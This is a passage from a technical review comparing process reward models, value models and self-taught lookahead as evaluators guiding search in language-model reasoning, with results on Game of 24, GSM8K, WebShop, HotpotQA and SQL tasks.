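| Sampled paths | OVM | PRM | PRM-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65.8% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| 100 | 68.9% | 69.1% | 70.4% |

Without guidance the share was about 33%, so all three evaluators roughly doubled it. PRM-O's lead is small but appears at both sample sizes. However, training the PRM and PRM-O took 2.6 million step judgements by GPT-4, compared with 7,473 reference answers for OVM.

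### Why the puzzle and the word problems differ

Yu and colleagues attributed the difference to how often the two kinds of step label agree. In the Game of 24, the PRM and PRM-O labels matched for 56.9% of steps, so more than four in ten steps were legal but useless. In GSM8K, the labels matched for 98.6% of steps. On word problems, an evaluator trained to judge only whether steps are correct therefore gets nearly the same training as one that also judges whether they help.

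The 98.6% for GSM8K was not measured in the same way as the figure for the puzzle. In the puzzle, a program checked every step against all the solutions. In GSM8K, GPT-4 marked each step "correct", "incorrect" or "unnecessary", and only the "unnecessary" steps got different labels from the PRM and PRM-O. The 98.6% therefore means that GPT-4 called 1.4% of steps unnecessary. Yu and colleagues also describe it as the share of correct steps that lead to correct answers, but they did not measure that with rollouts. GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human annotators about 86% of the time on a sample of 116 solutions, so its errors could easily outnumber the steps it called unnecessary. Still, the similar search results suggest that harmful correct steps are uncommon in these problems.

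The PRM's failure on the puzzle is therefore poor evidence against correctness labels in general. In the Game of 24, every step permanently uses up two numbers, and a legal step often makes the puzzle unsolvable. In most school mathematics, the solver can still reach the answer after writing a true but unhelpful line. Dead ends can be rare in other planning puzzles too. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about a million steps across 11 domains and got few dead ends, because several of the domains remain solvable from almost any position. To predict whether the puzzle result will carry over to a new task, it would help to know how often a correct step in that task makes the goal unreachable.

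A weakness of outcome labels is that they reward lucky answers. Yu and colleagues found Game of 24 solutions with wrong intermediate steps and a correct final expression. The PRM and PRM-O tend to reject these solutions. The outcome-trained model accepts them, which may be why it was slightly better at re-ranking. Accepting them helps if only the answer matters, but it is a fault if someone will rely on the reasoning.

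### Predicting both, or predicting progress

Since each kind of score misses something, one option is to predict both. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) does this with BiRM, a single network with one output that predicts whether the current step is correct and another that predicts whether the solution will end correctly. The design borrows from A\*, a search algorithm that ranks each unfinished path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining.

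The paper is motivated by the claim that value models are weak at early steps and PRMs at late ones. The first weakness fits what Wang and colleagues saw with LiteSearch, whose value model underrated good opening steps. The weakness of PRMs at late steps is harder to explain. Perhaps it arises because a correctness score doesn't measure how close the solution is to an answer, which matters more near the end.

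Suppose a search adds the correctness and value outputs. The opening 4 + 9 would score about 1 + 0, and 13 − 9 would score about 1 + 0.3 if the generator solves 30% of its attempts from 4, 4, 10. Both steps are correct, so the difference in score comes from the value output. At the start of a long word problem, where the value output is unreliable, the correctness output could matter more.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) takes a third position, that a step's score should reflect how much it changes the chance of success. The paper argues against scoring correctness because a model may need to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to an answer. If V(s) is the chance of success from state s, the progress made by step a is

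progress(s, a) = V(s·a) − V(s)

If a generator solves 10% of its attempts from 4, 9, 10, 13 and 30% from 4, 4, 10, the opening step 13 − 9 has a progress score of +0.2, while 4 + 9 scores −0.1. Progress ranks steps from the same state in the same order as value does, because it subtracts the same number from each step's value. The rankings can differ when a beam compares steps from different states, because progress favours a step that improves a poor position over one that leaves a good position unchanged.

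The paper measures a step's progress by how much it changes the chance that a second model, called a prover, solves the problem, instead of using the generator's chance. A strong prover would solve the problem after almost any step, so scoring steps by its chance of success alone would give trivial steps high scores. The change in that chance is close to zero for those steps.

### What step scorers respond to

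An evaluator is trained to predict its labels, but it may do so using whatever clues are easiest to find. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* by hiding parts of the solution.

They split each step into a plan in words and the calculation that carries it out. Monte Carlo tree search on training problems from GSM8K and MATH then supplied pairs of steps whose estimated chances of success differed by more than 0.7. Ma and colleagues trained evaluators to prefer the better step in each pair, and used them to choose among five candidates at every step of new solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the results for evaluators built on DeepSeek-Math-7B:

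| What the evaluator sees | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All plans and calculations | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| All calculations, no plans | 85.8% | 39.6% |
| Latest calculation only | 82.1% | 37.5% |
| Everything except the latest calculation | 79.4% | 31.0% |

Removing the words made no significant difference. The latest calculation alone gave about half of the gain on GSM8K and 85% of it on MATH, and the earlier calculations added the rest. Ma and colleagues conclude that such models can judge whether one equation follows from another but have trouble judging a plan written in words.

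The last row matters most for the dispute over labels. These evaluators were trained on chances of success, but they helped little in choosing between plans before the generator had carried them out. They seem to have learned mainly to recognise bad calculations, which they would also have learned from correctness labels. The evidence is mixed, though: an evaluator built on Qwen2-7B gained 3.3 points on GSM8K from plans without the latest calculation, but only 0.2 on MATH.

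An evaluator trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts also raised a 70-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 48.5% to 54.1%. This is easier to explain if the evaluator detected faulty calculations than if it had learned the smaller model's chances of success. Search with these evaluators also tended to favour shorter solutions, so their scores may have depended partly on length.

### Labels from people, models and rollouts

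Step labels can come from people, language models or rollouts, and the errors differ by source. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter network on each kind of label. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public set of mathematical solutions with hand-marked steps, and the language-model labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For the rollout labels, a model continued from each step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

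They tested the evaluators on finding the first error in a solution, using ProcessBench, and on choosing the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on its GSM8K problems | F1 on its Omni-MATH problems | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
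| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |

The model judge and the rollouts labelled the same solutions, so they can be compared directly. The human-labelled set covers different solutions and is much smaller, which makes its lead in finding errors more impressive.

The order reverses when the evaluators choose among finished solutions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. A strict evaluator loses points for marking these down, because this test counts only answers. On such solutions in ProcessBench, an evaluator trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. However, only one point separates the three sources in the reversed order, and all of them did worse than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

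The meaning of the labels also affects how a program should combine step scores into one score for a solution. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest makes sense if each is the chance that a step is correct, but not if each is the chance of eventual success. A Game of 24 solution might have values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 as it approaches 24, and their product is 0.18 even though the solution is certainly correct. The last score already reflects the earlier steps, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that using it alone worked best for evaluators trained on rollouts.

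#### How rollouts mislabel steps

Rollouts can mark correct steps as wrong and wrong steps as correct. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with human labels on ProcessBench. On questions that the model completing the solution rarely solved, it often failed even from a correct prefix, so the labels put the first error too early. Stronger models sometimes repaired a mistake and reached the right answer, so the labels put the first error too late.

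Xie and colleagues found that rollout labels matched human ones for only 61% to 67% of steps in a test set from PRM800K. Neither more capable models nor more rollouts removed the mismatch. This would be expected if rollout labels measure a step's chance of success while human labels measure its correctness. More rollouts improve the estimate of the chance of success, but even a perfect estimate can be wrong about whether the step is correct.

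As a partial remedy, Xie and colleagues use a language model to check whether a successful rollout explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, they count that rollout as a failure. They then replace labels that differ sharply from the trained evaluator's score. The first change raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4.

Ding and colleagues adjust for the strength of the model. They label steps shortly before the apparent error with the success rate of the step's rollouts divided by the model's success rate on the whole question, up to a maximum of 1. If a step's rollouts succeed 30% of the time, its label is 1 when the model also solves the whole question 30% of the time, because the step did no harm, and 0.33 when the model solves it 90% of the time. The label resembles a measure of progress.

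Zhang, Zheng and colleagues keep a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agree on where the first error is. This filter discarded about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, but an evaluator trained on the rest found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.5 million filtered examples, reached an F1 of 73.5 and beat majority voting by 1.4 points when choosing among eight solutions.

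They also found that raising the number of successful rollouts required for a "correct" label made the evaluator worse. Yet *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that positive steps with very few successful rollouts act like mislabelled errors and harm training. Both findings can be true if some of these steps are errors that a later rollout happened to fix and others are correct steps on hard problems. Labelling them all as errors would mislabel the correct ones, so leaving them all out of training may be safer.

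For someone training a value model, much of this "noise" is no error at all. A wrong step that the generator usually repairs should have a high value. What remains is sampling error, which Li and colleagues address by training on the count of successes instead of treating the observed rate as exact. Their evaluator, BetaPRM, predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ, which is larger when the estimate is more reliable. The uncertainty of a score is

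σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Two steps can have the same score of 0.75 but different uncertainty, which is 0.19 when κ = 4 and 0.04 when κ = 99. When choosing among 16 solutions, discounting those with many uncertain steps improved results by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard process reward model (PRM), depending on the underlying model.

#### Human marks and exact planners

Human labels aren't perfect either. Pisano and Navigli point out that PRM800K's annotators qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. When Yu and colleagues had three master's students mark the same solutions, each pair agreed on 88% to 91% of the labels.

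Pisano and Navigli get around both human and rollout errors by using problems that an exact planner can solve. The planner's labels combine correctness with usefulness on one scale:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Legal, but makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Requires going back to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Makes progress, but not by a shortest route | 0.75 |
| Belongs to a shortest solution | 1 |

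On this scale 4 + 9 would get 0.25, still above an arithmetic mistake.

The filtered 7-billion-parameter model from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues was at first trained only on mathematics. It reached an F1 of 44.0 at finding errors in planning solutions and 17.3 in a planning domain held out from training. After further training on the planner's labels, it reached 92.1 and 90.3, and its mathematics score barely changed. When Pisano and Navigli added the planning data to a weaker evaluator trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, its mathematics score also improved, from 30.4 to 44.0. These experiments added new problems and a new kind of label at the same time, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from grading usefulness as well as correctness.

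## Trained values, self-evaluation and an oracle compared on the same puzzles

Feng and colleagues compared prompted evaluators with a trained one, keeping the generator and the search fixed. Two later experiments on the Game of 24 add an oracle to the comparison. Mendes and Ritter trained their evaluator with *self-taught lookahead*, which needs neither step labels nor final answers. Salahi, Gurusankar and Edamadaka trained theirs on solved puzzles. Their paper, *More Effectively Searching Trees of Thought for Increased Reasoning Ability*, was a student project for a Stanford course in 2024.

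### How self-taught lookahead works

A state is often easier to judge after one more step. It takes some trial and error to see that 4, 4 and 10 can make 24, but 4 and 6 obviously can. Self-taught lookahead uses the easier judgement as a training target for the harder one. Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator proposes next steps from a state that the search has reached, and the current evaluator scores the state that each step leads to.
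2. The highest of these scores, multiplied by a discount factor, becomes the new target for the original state.
3. A program writes out the best step, the state it produced and the evaluator's reason for scoring that state highly.
4. After collecting such examples from many states, the program fine-tunes the evaluator to write this text and then the target score.

As a formula, the target for state s is

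y(s) = γ × max over a in A(s) of V(s·a)

where V is the current evaluator, A(s) is the set of steps that the generator proposed, s·a is the state after step a, and γ is the discount factor, which Mendes and Ritter set to 1.

For the Game of 24, their evaluator uses the labels from Tree of Thoughts, with "sure" worth 20, "likely" 1 and "impossible" 0.001. Suppose the untrained evaluator calls 4, 4, 10 "likely", and the generator proposes five steps from it:

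| Step | Numbers left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | 20 |
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | 0.001 |
| 4 × 4 = 16 | 10, 16 | 0.001 |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 4, 14 | 0.001 |
| 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 1, 10 | 0.001 |

The new target is 1 × 20 = 20, so the state moves from "likely" to "sure". In the training text, subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24. The target for the dead end 10, 13, 13 becomes 0.001, even if the untrained evaluator rates it "likely", because each pair of numbers it leads to is easy to reject.

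Given a state, the trained evaluator writes out a good next step and its predicted result, then gives a reason and a score. This provides the benefit of lookahead without expanding the state in the search, though each judgement takes more text than a label alone.

Mendes and Ritter describe the method as a chain-of-thought version of *value iteration*, a classical algorithm that repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best value available one step later. With γ = 1, the formula matches the earlier recursion for solvability, except that it uses the evaluator's judgement instead of the truth. The target is therefore closer to solvability than to this generator's chance of success. However, the maximum covers only the steps the generator proposed, so if the generator never proposes 10 − 4, the target for 4, 4, 10 will be too low.

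Taking a maximum also makes the targets vulnerable to overconfident judgements. A dead end gets a low target only if all its successors score low, while a solvable state needs just one correct high score among its successors. If the evaluator wrongly approves each dead-end successor 10% of the time, it will approve at least one of five 41% of the time. Mendes and Ritter reduce this problem by judging each state three times and using the median. If the errors were independent, this would cut the 41% to about 13%. However, the median can also make the evaluator miss solvable states more often. An evaluator that finds the solution from 4, 4, 10 in 40% of its attempts will find it at least twice in three attempts, as the median requires, only 35% of the time.

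### Results on the Game of 24

Mendes and Ritter started with the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran four rounds of 25 puzzles each. In each round, they restarted from the original model and fine-tuned it on the examples from all rounds so far. If a state's score differed between rounds, they kept the latest. The training text totaled about 29,000 tokens, far less text than the 90,000 sampled solutions that Yu and colleagues used for their value model.

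GPT-4o proposed the steps in every condition, and a beam search kept the five best states at each step. The evaluator was the Llama model, GPT-4o itself or the exact recursive solver. The test puzzles were 50 from the training rounds and 50 unseen ones that people find harder.

On both sets, the trained Llama model matched or beat GPT-4o as an evaluator, although it is much smaller and its training used no labels. Mendes and Ritter plot the success rates and the remaining gap to the exact solver but don't list the numbers.

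Success on the seen puzzles rose over the first three rounds of training. On the unseen puzzles, it first fell below its level with the untrained evaluator, then rose. Mendes and Ritter suggest that the original model generalises better than the models from early rounds, which have not yet learned from the more accurate judgements of final states.

This explanation is plausible given how the targets change between rounds. A single remaining number is trivial to judge, so the first round gives good targets for states with two numbers. But the first-round targets for states with three numbers still depend on how well the untrained model judges states with two, and they improve only in the second round, after the model has learned to judge those better. The search has to rank these three-number states after its first step, where most unguided attempts already go wrong.

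Overfitting would produce the same pattern. The first round covers only 25 puzzles, and the model trains on each example ten times, so it could easily learn those states at the expense of others. Later rounds add puzzles, which would also reduce overfitting. Running a second round on the original 25 puzzles would help separate the two explanations, because it would improve the targets without adding variety.

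An unseen puzzle can still lead to a state that appeared in training, because different puzzles share many intermediate states. For example, 1, 1, 3, 8 and 1, 3, 3, 5 both lead to 1, 3, 8. When Salahi and colleagues collected the useful intermediate states from listed solutions to all 1,362 puzzles, they got 16,229 examples but only 906 distinct states. However, the unseen puzzles were harder, which would tend to understate how well the evaluator generalises.

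#### How much 50 puzzles can show

When two evaluators are tested on the same puzzles, only the puzzles that exactly one of them solves give evidence of a difference between them. If there were ten such puzzles in a set of 50, one evaluator would have to solve at least nine of them for a standard sign test to find the difference significant at the 5% level, a gap of 16 percentage points. Even if one evaluator solved all the puzzles on which they differed, there would have to be at least six, a gap of 12 points.

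Fifty puzzles can be enough to detect a large improvement over a poor evaluator, but they are too few to show that two good evaluators are equal. The trained model matched GPT-4o, but the true difference could be several points in either direction. Mendes and Ritter report significance tests for their other two tasks but not for the puzzles.

### A student comparison with published numbers

Salahi and colleagues list their success rates. Their generator, the open model Mixtral-8x7B, often proposed steps with numbers that weren't available. They therefore had a program reject those steps and do the arithmetic. All three evaluators had this help, so they only had to judge whether a legal step was useful.

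The self-evaluation condition used Mixtral with the three Tree of Thoughts labels. The trained evaluator was Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 906 states that lead to 24 and 906 that don't. To get convincing bad examples, the students changed one operation in a correct solution. For instance, starting from 1, 1, 11 and 11, the step 1 + 1 = 2 leaves 2, 11 and 11, which add up to 24. Changing the step to 1 × 1 = 1 leaves 1, 11 and 11, which can't make 24.

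They trained the evaluator on pairs of good and bad states with the loss

−log σ(r(good) − r(bad)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the evaluator's score. The loss is 0.31 if the solvable state scores one point higher than the unsolvable one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores of solvable states above those of unsolvable ones. The scores can't be read as probabilities.

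The oracle was a lookup table of all the states on the way to a listed solution. The students tested each evaluator on the 100 easiest puzzles, using beam search and Monte Carlo tree search with different numbers of branches. A puzzle counted as solved if any branch reached 24.

| Search | Mixtral judges | Trained Mistral-7B judges | Lookup oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 1 branch | 18.2% | 47.5% | 32.3% |
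| Beam search, 3 branches | 41.4% | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Beam search, 5 branches | 66.7% | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| Tree search, 3 branches | 48.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Tree search, 5 branches | 47.5% | 65.7% | 59.6% |

With one branch, the trained evaluator's solve rate was 29 points higher than that of Mixtral judging its own steps. With five branches in a beam search, all three evaluators were within about 5 points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance. A wide beam can succeed even when the evaluator makes many mistakes, because only one of the five states it keeps has to lead to 24. The experiment with GPT-4o also kept five states, so a narrower beam would have been a harder test of whether the small trained model judges as well as GPT-4o.

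The oracle did worse than the trained evaluator in three of the five searches, by 15 points in the narrowest search. Salahi and colleagues attribute the oracle's low success rates to the generator, which never proposed a useful first step for the puzzle 9, 9, 11, 12. That explains why the oracle left some puzzles unsolved, but not why it did worse than the trained evaluator with the same generator.

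The 15-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so chance alone doesn't explain it well either. The trained evaluator may have ranked the solvable states in a helpful order, while the oracle gave them all a score of 100. The oracle's lookup table may also have been incomplete. It contained only states from the solutions on 4nums.com, so if the site omitted a solution, the oracle could score a solvable state as 0. A recursive solver doesn't depend on such a list, but the student oracle does, so its results are a poor guide to the highest success rate an evaluator could achieve.

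The trained evaluator also had an advantage, because its training states came from all 1,362 puzzles, including the ones in the test. Its result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to recognise useful states, but not that it can recognise new ones. This doesn't affect the speed comparison, in which judging one state took 3.5 seconds with Mixtral, 0.53 seconds with the trained model and 0.00002 seconds with the lookup table.

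### Web shopping and questions from Wikipedia

The case for self-taught lookahead rests more on tasks without an exact solver. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent must find and buy a product given a short description of it. Mendes and Ritter let the agent explore 50 training tasks, which produced nearly 1,500 examples, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on those examples for one round. The search then took the highest-scoring action at each step.

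Each evaluator was tested on 500 new tasks with two different generators. The score is the average reward, which gives partial credit, and success requires the right purchase. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate would be lower with a single attempt.

| Evaluator | Success, GPT-3.5 proposes | Score, GPT-3.5 proposes | Success, GPT-4o proposes | Score, GPT-4o proposes |
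|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 26.4% | 67.7 | 25.8% | 67.2 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 24.6% | 66.3 | 25.6% | 66.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.6% | 70.6 | 38.8% | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 71.5 | 40.8% | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with self-taught lookahead | 36.6% | 72.8 | 40.6% | 74.2 |

The trained model clearly outperformed the untrained one with both generators. With GPT-3.5 proposing actions, success rose from 26.4% to 36.6%, which is the 39% relative increase reported in Mendes and Ritter's abstract. Learning what happens after each click seems to have mattered more than general training in reasoning, since the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output judged no better than the ordinary one.

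The comparison with GPT-4o is less clear. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, GPT-4o's success rate was 4 points higher, but the trained Llama's average score was slightly higher. The smaller model may have led to more purchases that were nearly right and fewer that were exactly right. With GPT-4o as the generator, the two evaluators had almost the same success rate.

Mendes and Ritter also tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 chose what to search for, and the agent answered 56.4% of 500 questions correctly with the untrained Llama as evaluator, 57.6% with GPT-4o and 61.8% with the trained Llama. Only the trained Llama's lead over the untrained one was statistically significant.

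These two tasks show how misleading a test of 50 can be, because Mendes and Ritter also report results on sets of that size:

| Task, with GPT-3.5 as generator | Test tasks | GPT-4o judges | Trained Llama judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 50 | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| WebShop | 500 | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| HotpotQA | 500 | 57.6% | 61.8% |

In both cases, the evaluator that led on 50 tasks was behind on 500. The Game of 24 results cover only sets of 50, so the ranking of the trained model and GPT-4o could also reverse on a larger set.

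#### When a second round makes things worse

Several rounds of training helped on the puzzles, but on WebShop a second round reduced success to 26.0%, about the same as with no training. Mendes and Ritter read some of the evaluator's written lookaheads and found that its prediction of the second step often didn't match the real site. An evaluator can learn to predict the result of 10 − 4, but not which products a search will return before it has seen the page.

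The discount factor also had a surprisingly large effect. Success on WebShop was 46% with γ = 1 and 42% with γ = 0.99, but between 24% and 32% for values from 0.75 to 0.95. In a single round, discounting multiplies all the targets by the same number, so it doesn't change which state has the highest target. Perhaps the scores were harder to learn when they no longer agreed with the reasons written before them. The success rates appear to come from the set of 50 tasks, so some of the variation is probably noise.

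#### Cost

A small evaluator saves money because most judgements no longer go to a commercial model. At the prices Mendes and Ritter used, GPT-4o cost 50 times as much as Llama-3.1-8B per prompt token and 125 times as much per generated token. The whole search was only 5 times cheaper than with GPT-4o as the evaluator, because its cost still included proposing actions with GPT-3.5. This figure includes fine-tuning, which took 4.5 hours on one GPU and cost about $1.76.

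LATS, an earlier method, uses Monte Carlo tree search and learns from the real reward during the search. Self-taught lookahead cost 23 times less than LATS and visited half as many pages. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, gave the cost difference as 37 times. On the 50 tasks where both methods have results, self-taught lookahead solved 46% and LATS 38%, a difference of four tasks.

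LATS gets its reward by clicking "Buy Now", which is harmless in a simulated shop but not in a real one. An evaluator that doesn't need this feedback is therefore useful even if its judgements are a little worse. On WebShop, models with 3 billion parameters also performed nearly as well as GPT-4o as evaluators, so the savings could be even larger.

### How much ground truth the method uses

Mendes and Ritter say that their method improves value estimates without labelled data. This is true of the fine-tuning examples, since no person or solver labels the states and the agent gets no feedback on whether a purchase was right. But the method gets information about the ground truth in other ways.

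In the Game of 24, the prompt states the goal, and any competent model can recognise that a lone 24 meets it. Training therefore gets a nearly perfect signal at the end of every line of reasoning, much like that from a final-answer checker, and each round carries the signal one step further back. Success is less obvious in a purchase. The untrained model has to compare the product page with the request, and if it consistently misreads a detail such as the size, the mistake will carry over into the training examples. The untrained evaluator's prompts also contain worked examples of good judgements.

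In the puzzle experiment, GPT-4o, a stronger model than Llama, proposed the steps and did the arithmetic, and Llama learned to write text that included the best of these steps. Llama may therefore have improved partly by imitating GPT-4o's choices rather than by refining its own judgement. Repeating the experiment with Llama as both generator and evaluator would show how far it can improve by itself.

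Deciding when to stop training is a more practical difficulty. One round was best on WebShop, but on the unseen puzzles, stopping too early would have left the evaluator worse than before. Mendes and Ritter could see this because both tasks have known outcomes. Someone using the method without known outcomes could not, so it would be sensible to check each round on a small labelled set, even if none of it is used for training. The set would need more than 50 tasks to detect anything but a large drop.

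More ground truth can still help. AgentQ fine-tuned a 46.7-billion-parameter generator on searches that used real rewards and reached 50.5% on the full WebShop test, compared with 40.6% for the best result with self-taught lookahead. The systems use different generators, so the ten-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

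## How accurate an evaluator must be before search helps

Suppose a search in the Game of 24 keeps one state at each of its three steps, and the evaluator picks a solvable state with probability p each time. The search then succeeds with probability p³, which is 0.73 for p = 0.9, 0.51 for p = 0.8 and 0.22 for p = 0.6. To solve 90% of puzzles, the evaluator would have to choose correctly about 97% of the time, or about 99% if the problem had ten steps.

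This assumes that the generator always proposes at least one solvable state and that mistakes at different steps are unrelated. It also gives slightly low figures for the Game of 24, where the last choice is trivial because only two numbers are left. The figures for the two hard choices alone are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36.

A wider beam can tolerate a less accurate evaluator. Suppose the generator proposes ten states, only one of them solvable, and each of the nine dead ends independently has a 20% chance of outscoring it. A beam of width one keeps the solvable state only 13% of the time, while a beam of width five keeps it 98% of the time. Even if each dead end has a 40% chance of outscoring it, the wider beam keeps it 73% of the time. These figures are optimistic because an evaluator that underrates the solvable state will tend to score many dead ends above it at once.

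The example also shows that an evaluator can be 80% accurate on pairs of candidates and still rarely rank the right one first. The accuracy a search needs therefore depends on how accuracy is measured, and the two 2024 papers that shaped this debate measured it differently.

### Tree search against re-ranking

Chen, White and colleagues studied when tree search beats simple re-ranking. Their generator, the open code-writing model CodeLlama-13B, turned 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from the harder Bird dataset into SQL database queries, and wrote short Python programs for 500 GSM8K problems. They also tested *iterative correction*, in which the generator revises complete programs for up to ten rounds and the evaluator's scores determine which version to keep.

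Chen, White and colleagues first used a simulated evaluator that returns the true score with a set probability and the inverted score otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as this probability rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at every setting up to 0.8, then improved sharply and overtook both at 0.9. Iterative correction usually matched re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect. They concluded that the more elaborate methods need an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy.

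The crossover lies between the two settings, so 90% is approximate. Gains above that accuracy were modest. With a perfect evaluator, tree search beat re-ranking by 76.2% to 71.0% on Spider and by 29.3% to 27.0% on Bird, but only the Spider difference was statistically significant. The difference on GSM8K was not significant either, partly because tree search was so slow that it was tested on only 100 problems.

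Tree search may have needed such accuracy partly because each step inherited the score of its best completion. Suppose a bad step has five completions, all wrong. If the evaluator inverts 20% of its scores, at least one completion will look correct 67% of the time. If it inverts 10%, the chance is still 41%. Averaging the scores instead of taking the highest would make the search less sensitive to a single mistake, but would give less credit to a step from which the generator seldom reaches a correct answer.

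The evaluator judged only finished programs. Chen, White and colleagues tried scoring partial programs, which would have been much faster, but language models struggled with this in preliminary tests. Their threshold therefore does not directly measure how accurate a step-level evaluator has to be.

In the simulations, tree search took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods. With real evaluators on Bird, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question, compared with 16 to 24 for re-ranking. In that time, re-ranking could have been run on 75 or more programs instead of five, so a comparison with equal time would have been less favourable to tree search, at least with a good evaluator.

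### What real evaluators achieved

To see whether language models were accurate enough, Chen, White and colleagues asked them whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the program's score. They then measured pairwise accuracy, comparing only programs for the same question.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 54.0% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
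| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 62.1% | n/a |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

These figures can be compared with the simulated ones because, when scores are 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, an evaluator that gives the true score with probability 0.9 also has a pairwise accuracy of 90%. By this measure, only GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K passed the threshold, but it was too expensive to use in the full searches.

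Many of the mistakes were easy to prevent. In 25 of 50 sampled Bird pairs that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, the query it ranked higher could not run. Chen, White and colleagues therefore gave any program that failed to run a score of 0, which raised CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%. Also showing the evaluator the first rows of each query's result added less than a percentage point on Bird but about 5 points on Spider. On GSM8K, where wrong programs usually still run, the two changes together raised accuracy only from 62.2% to 70.6%.

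The table shows how these improvements affected the complete systems' accuracy on Spider. The generator alone answered 62.3% of the questions correctly when it always took the most likely next token.

| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
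| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, sees execution | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned, sees execution | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sees execution | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Simulated, no errors | up to 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

None of the first three evaluators improved on the generator's most likely answer. The fine-tuned evaluator given execution results brought re-ranking within a point of its maximum with five samples, but tree search did not outperform re-ranking when both used the same real evaluator. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 90.0% accuracy met the level supposedly required for tree search to help, yet tree search scored a point below re-ranking.

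On Bird, iterative correction scored about 3 points above re-ranking once the evaluators saw execution results, while tree search ranged from 2 points below re-ranking to 1.7 points above it. None of these differences was significant.

Chen, White and colleagues then examined the questions that re-ranking answered correctly and another method did not, using the fine-tuned evaluator for SQL and GPT-3.5 Turbo for mathematics. They attributed a failure to the evaluator if it had scored a wrong program above a correct one, and to the search if it had stopped before finding a correct program. Evaluator errors accounted for at least half of each method's failures on each task, including 17 of 28 for tree search on Spider, 12 of 24 on Bird and 6 of 9 on GSM8K.

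In 15 of its 37 failures on Spider, iterative correction had already found the right query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

The analysis leaves out the questions that only the other methods answered correctly. The success rates imply that tree search correctly answered about 17 such questions on Spider, so it did explore useful alternatives, but it lost more correct answers than it gained.

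### The case that the generator matters more

Chen, Wang and colleagues objected that the 90% threshold came from experiments with a single generator. They ran Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 with generators and evaluators of several sizes, keeping five states at each step and judging each state three times. Ordinary code removed illegal steps, so the evaluators only had to judge whether the remaining numbers could still make 24.

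The main comparison used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The figures are average success rates.

| Method | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Chain of thought | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Search, 2B evaluator | 0.2% | 10.8% |
| Search, 8B evaluator | 1.3% | 33.4% |
| Search, 70B evaluator | 1.9% | 33.8% |

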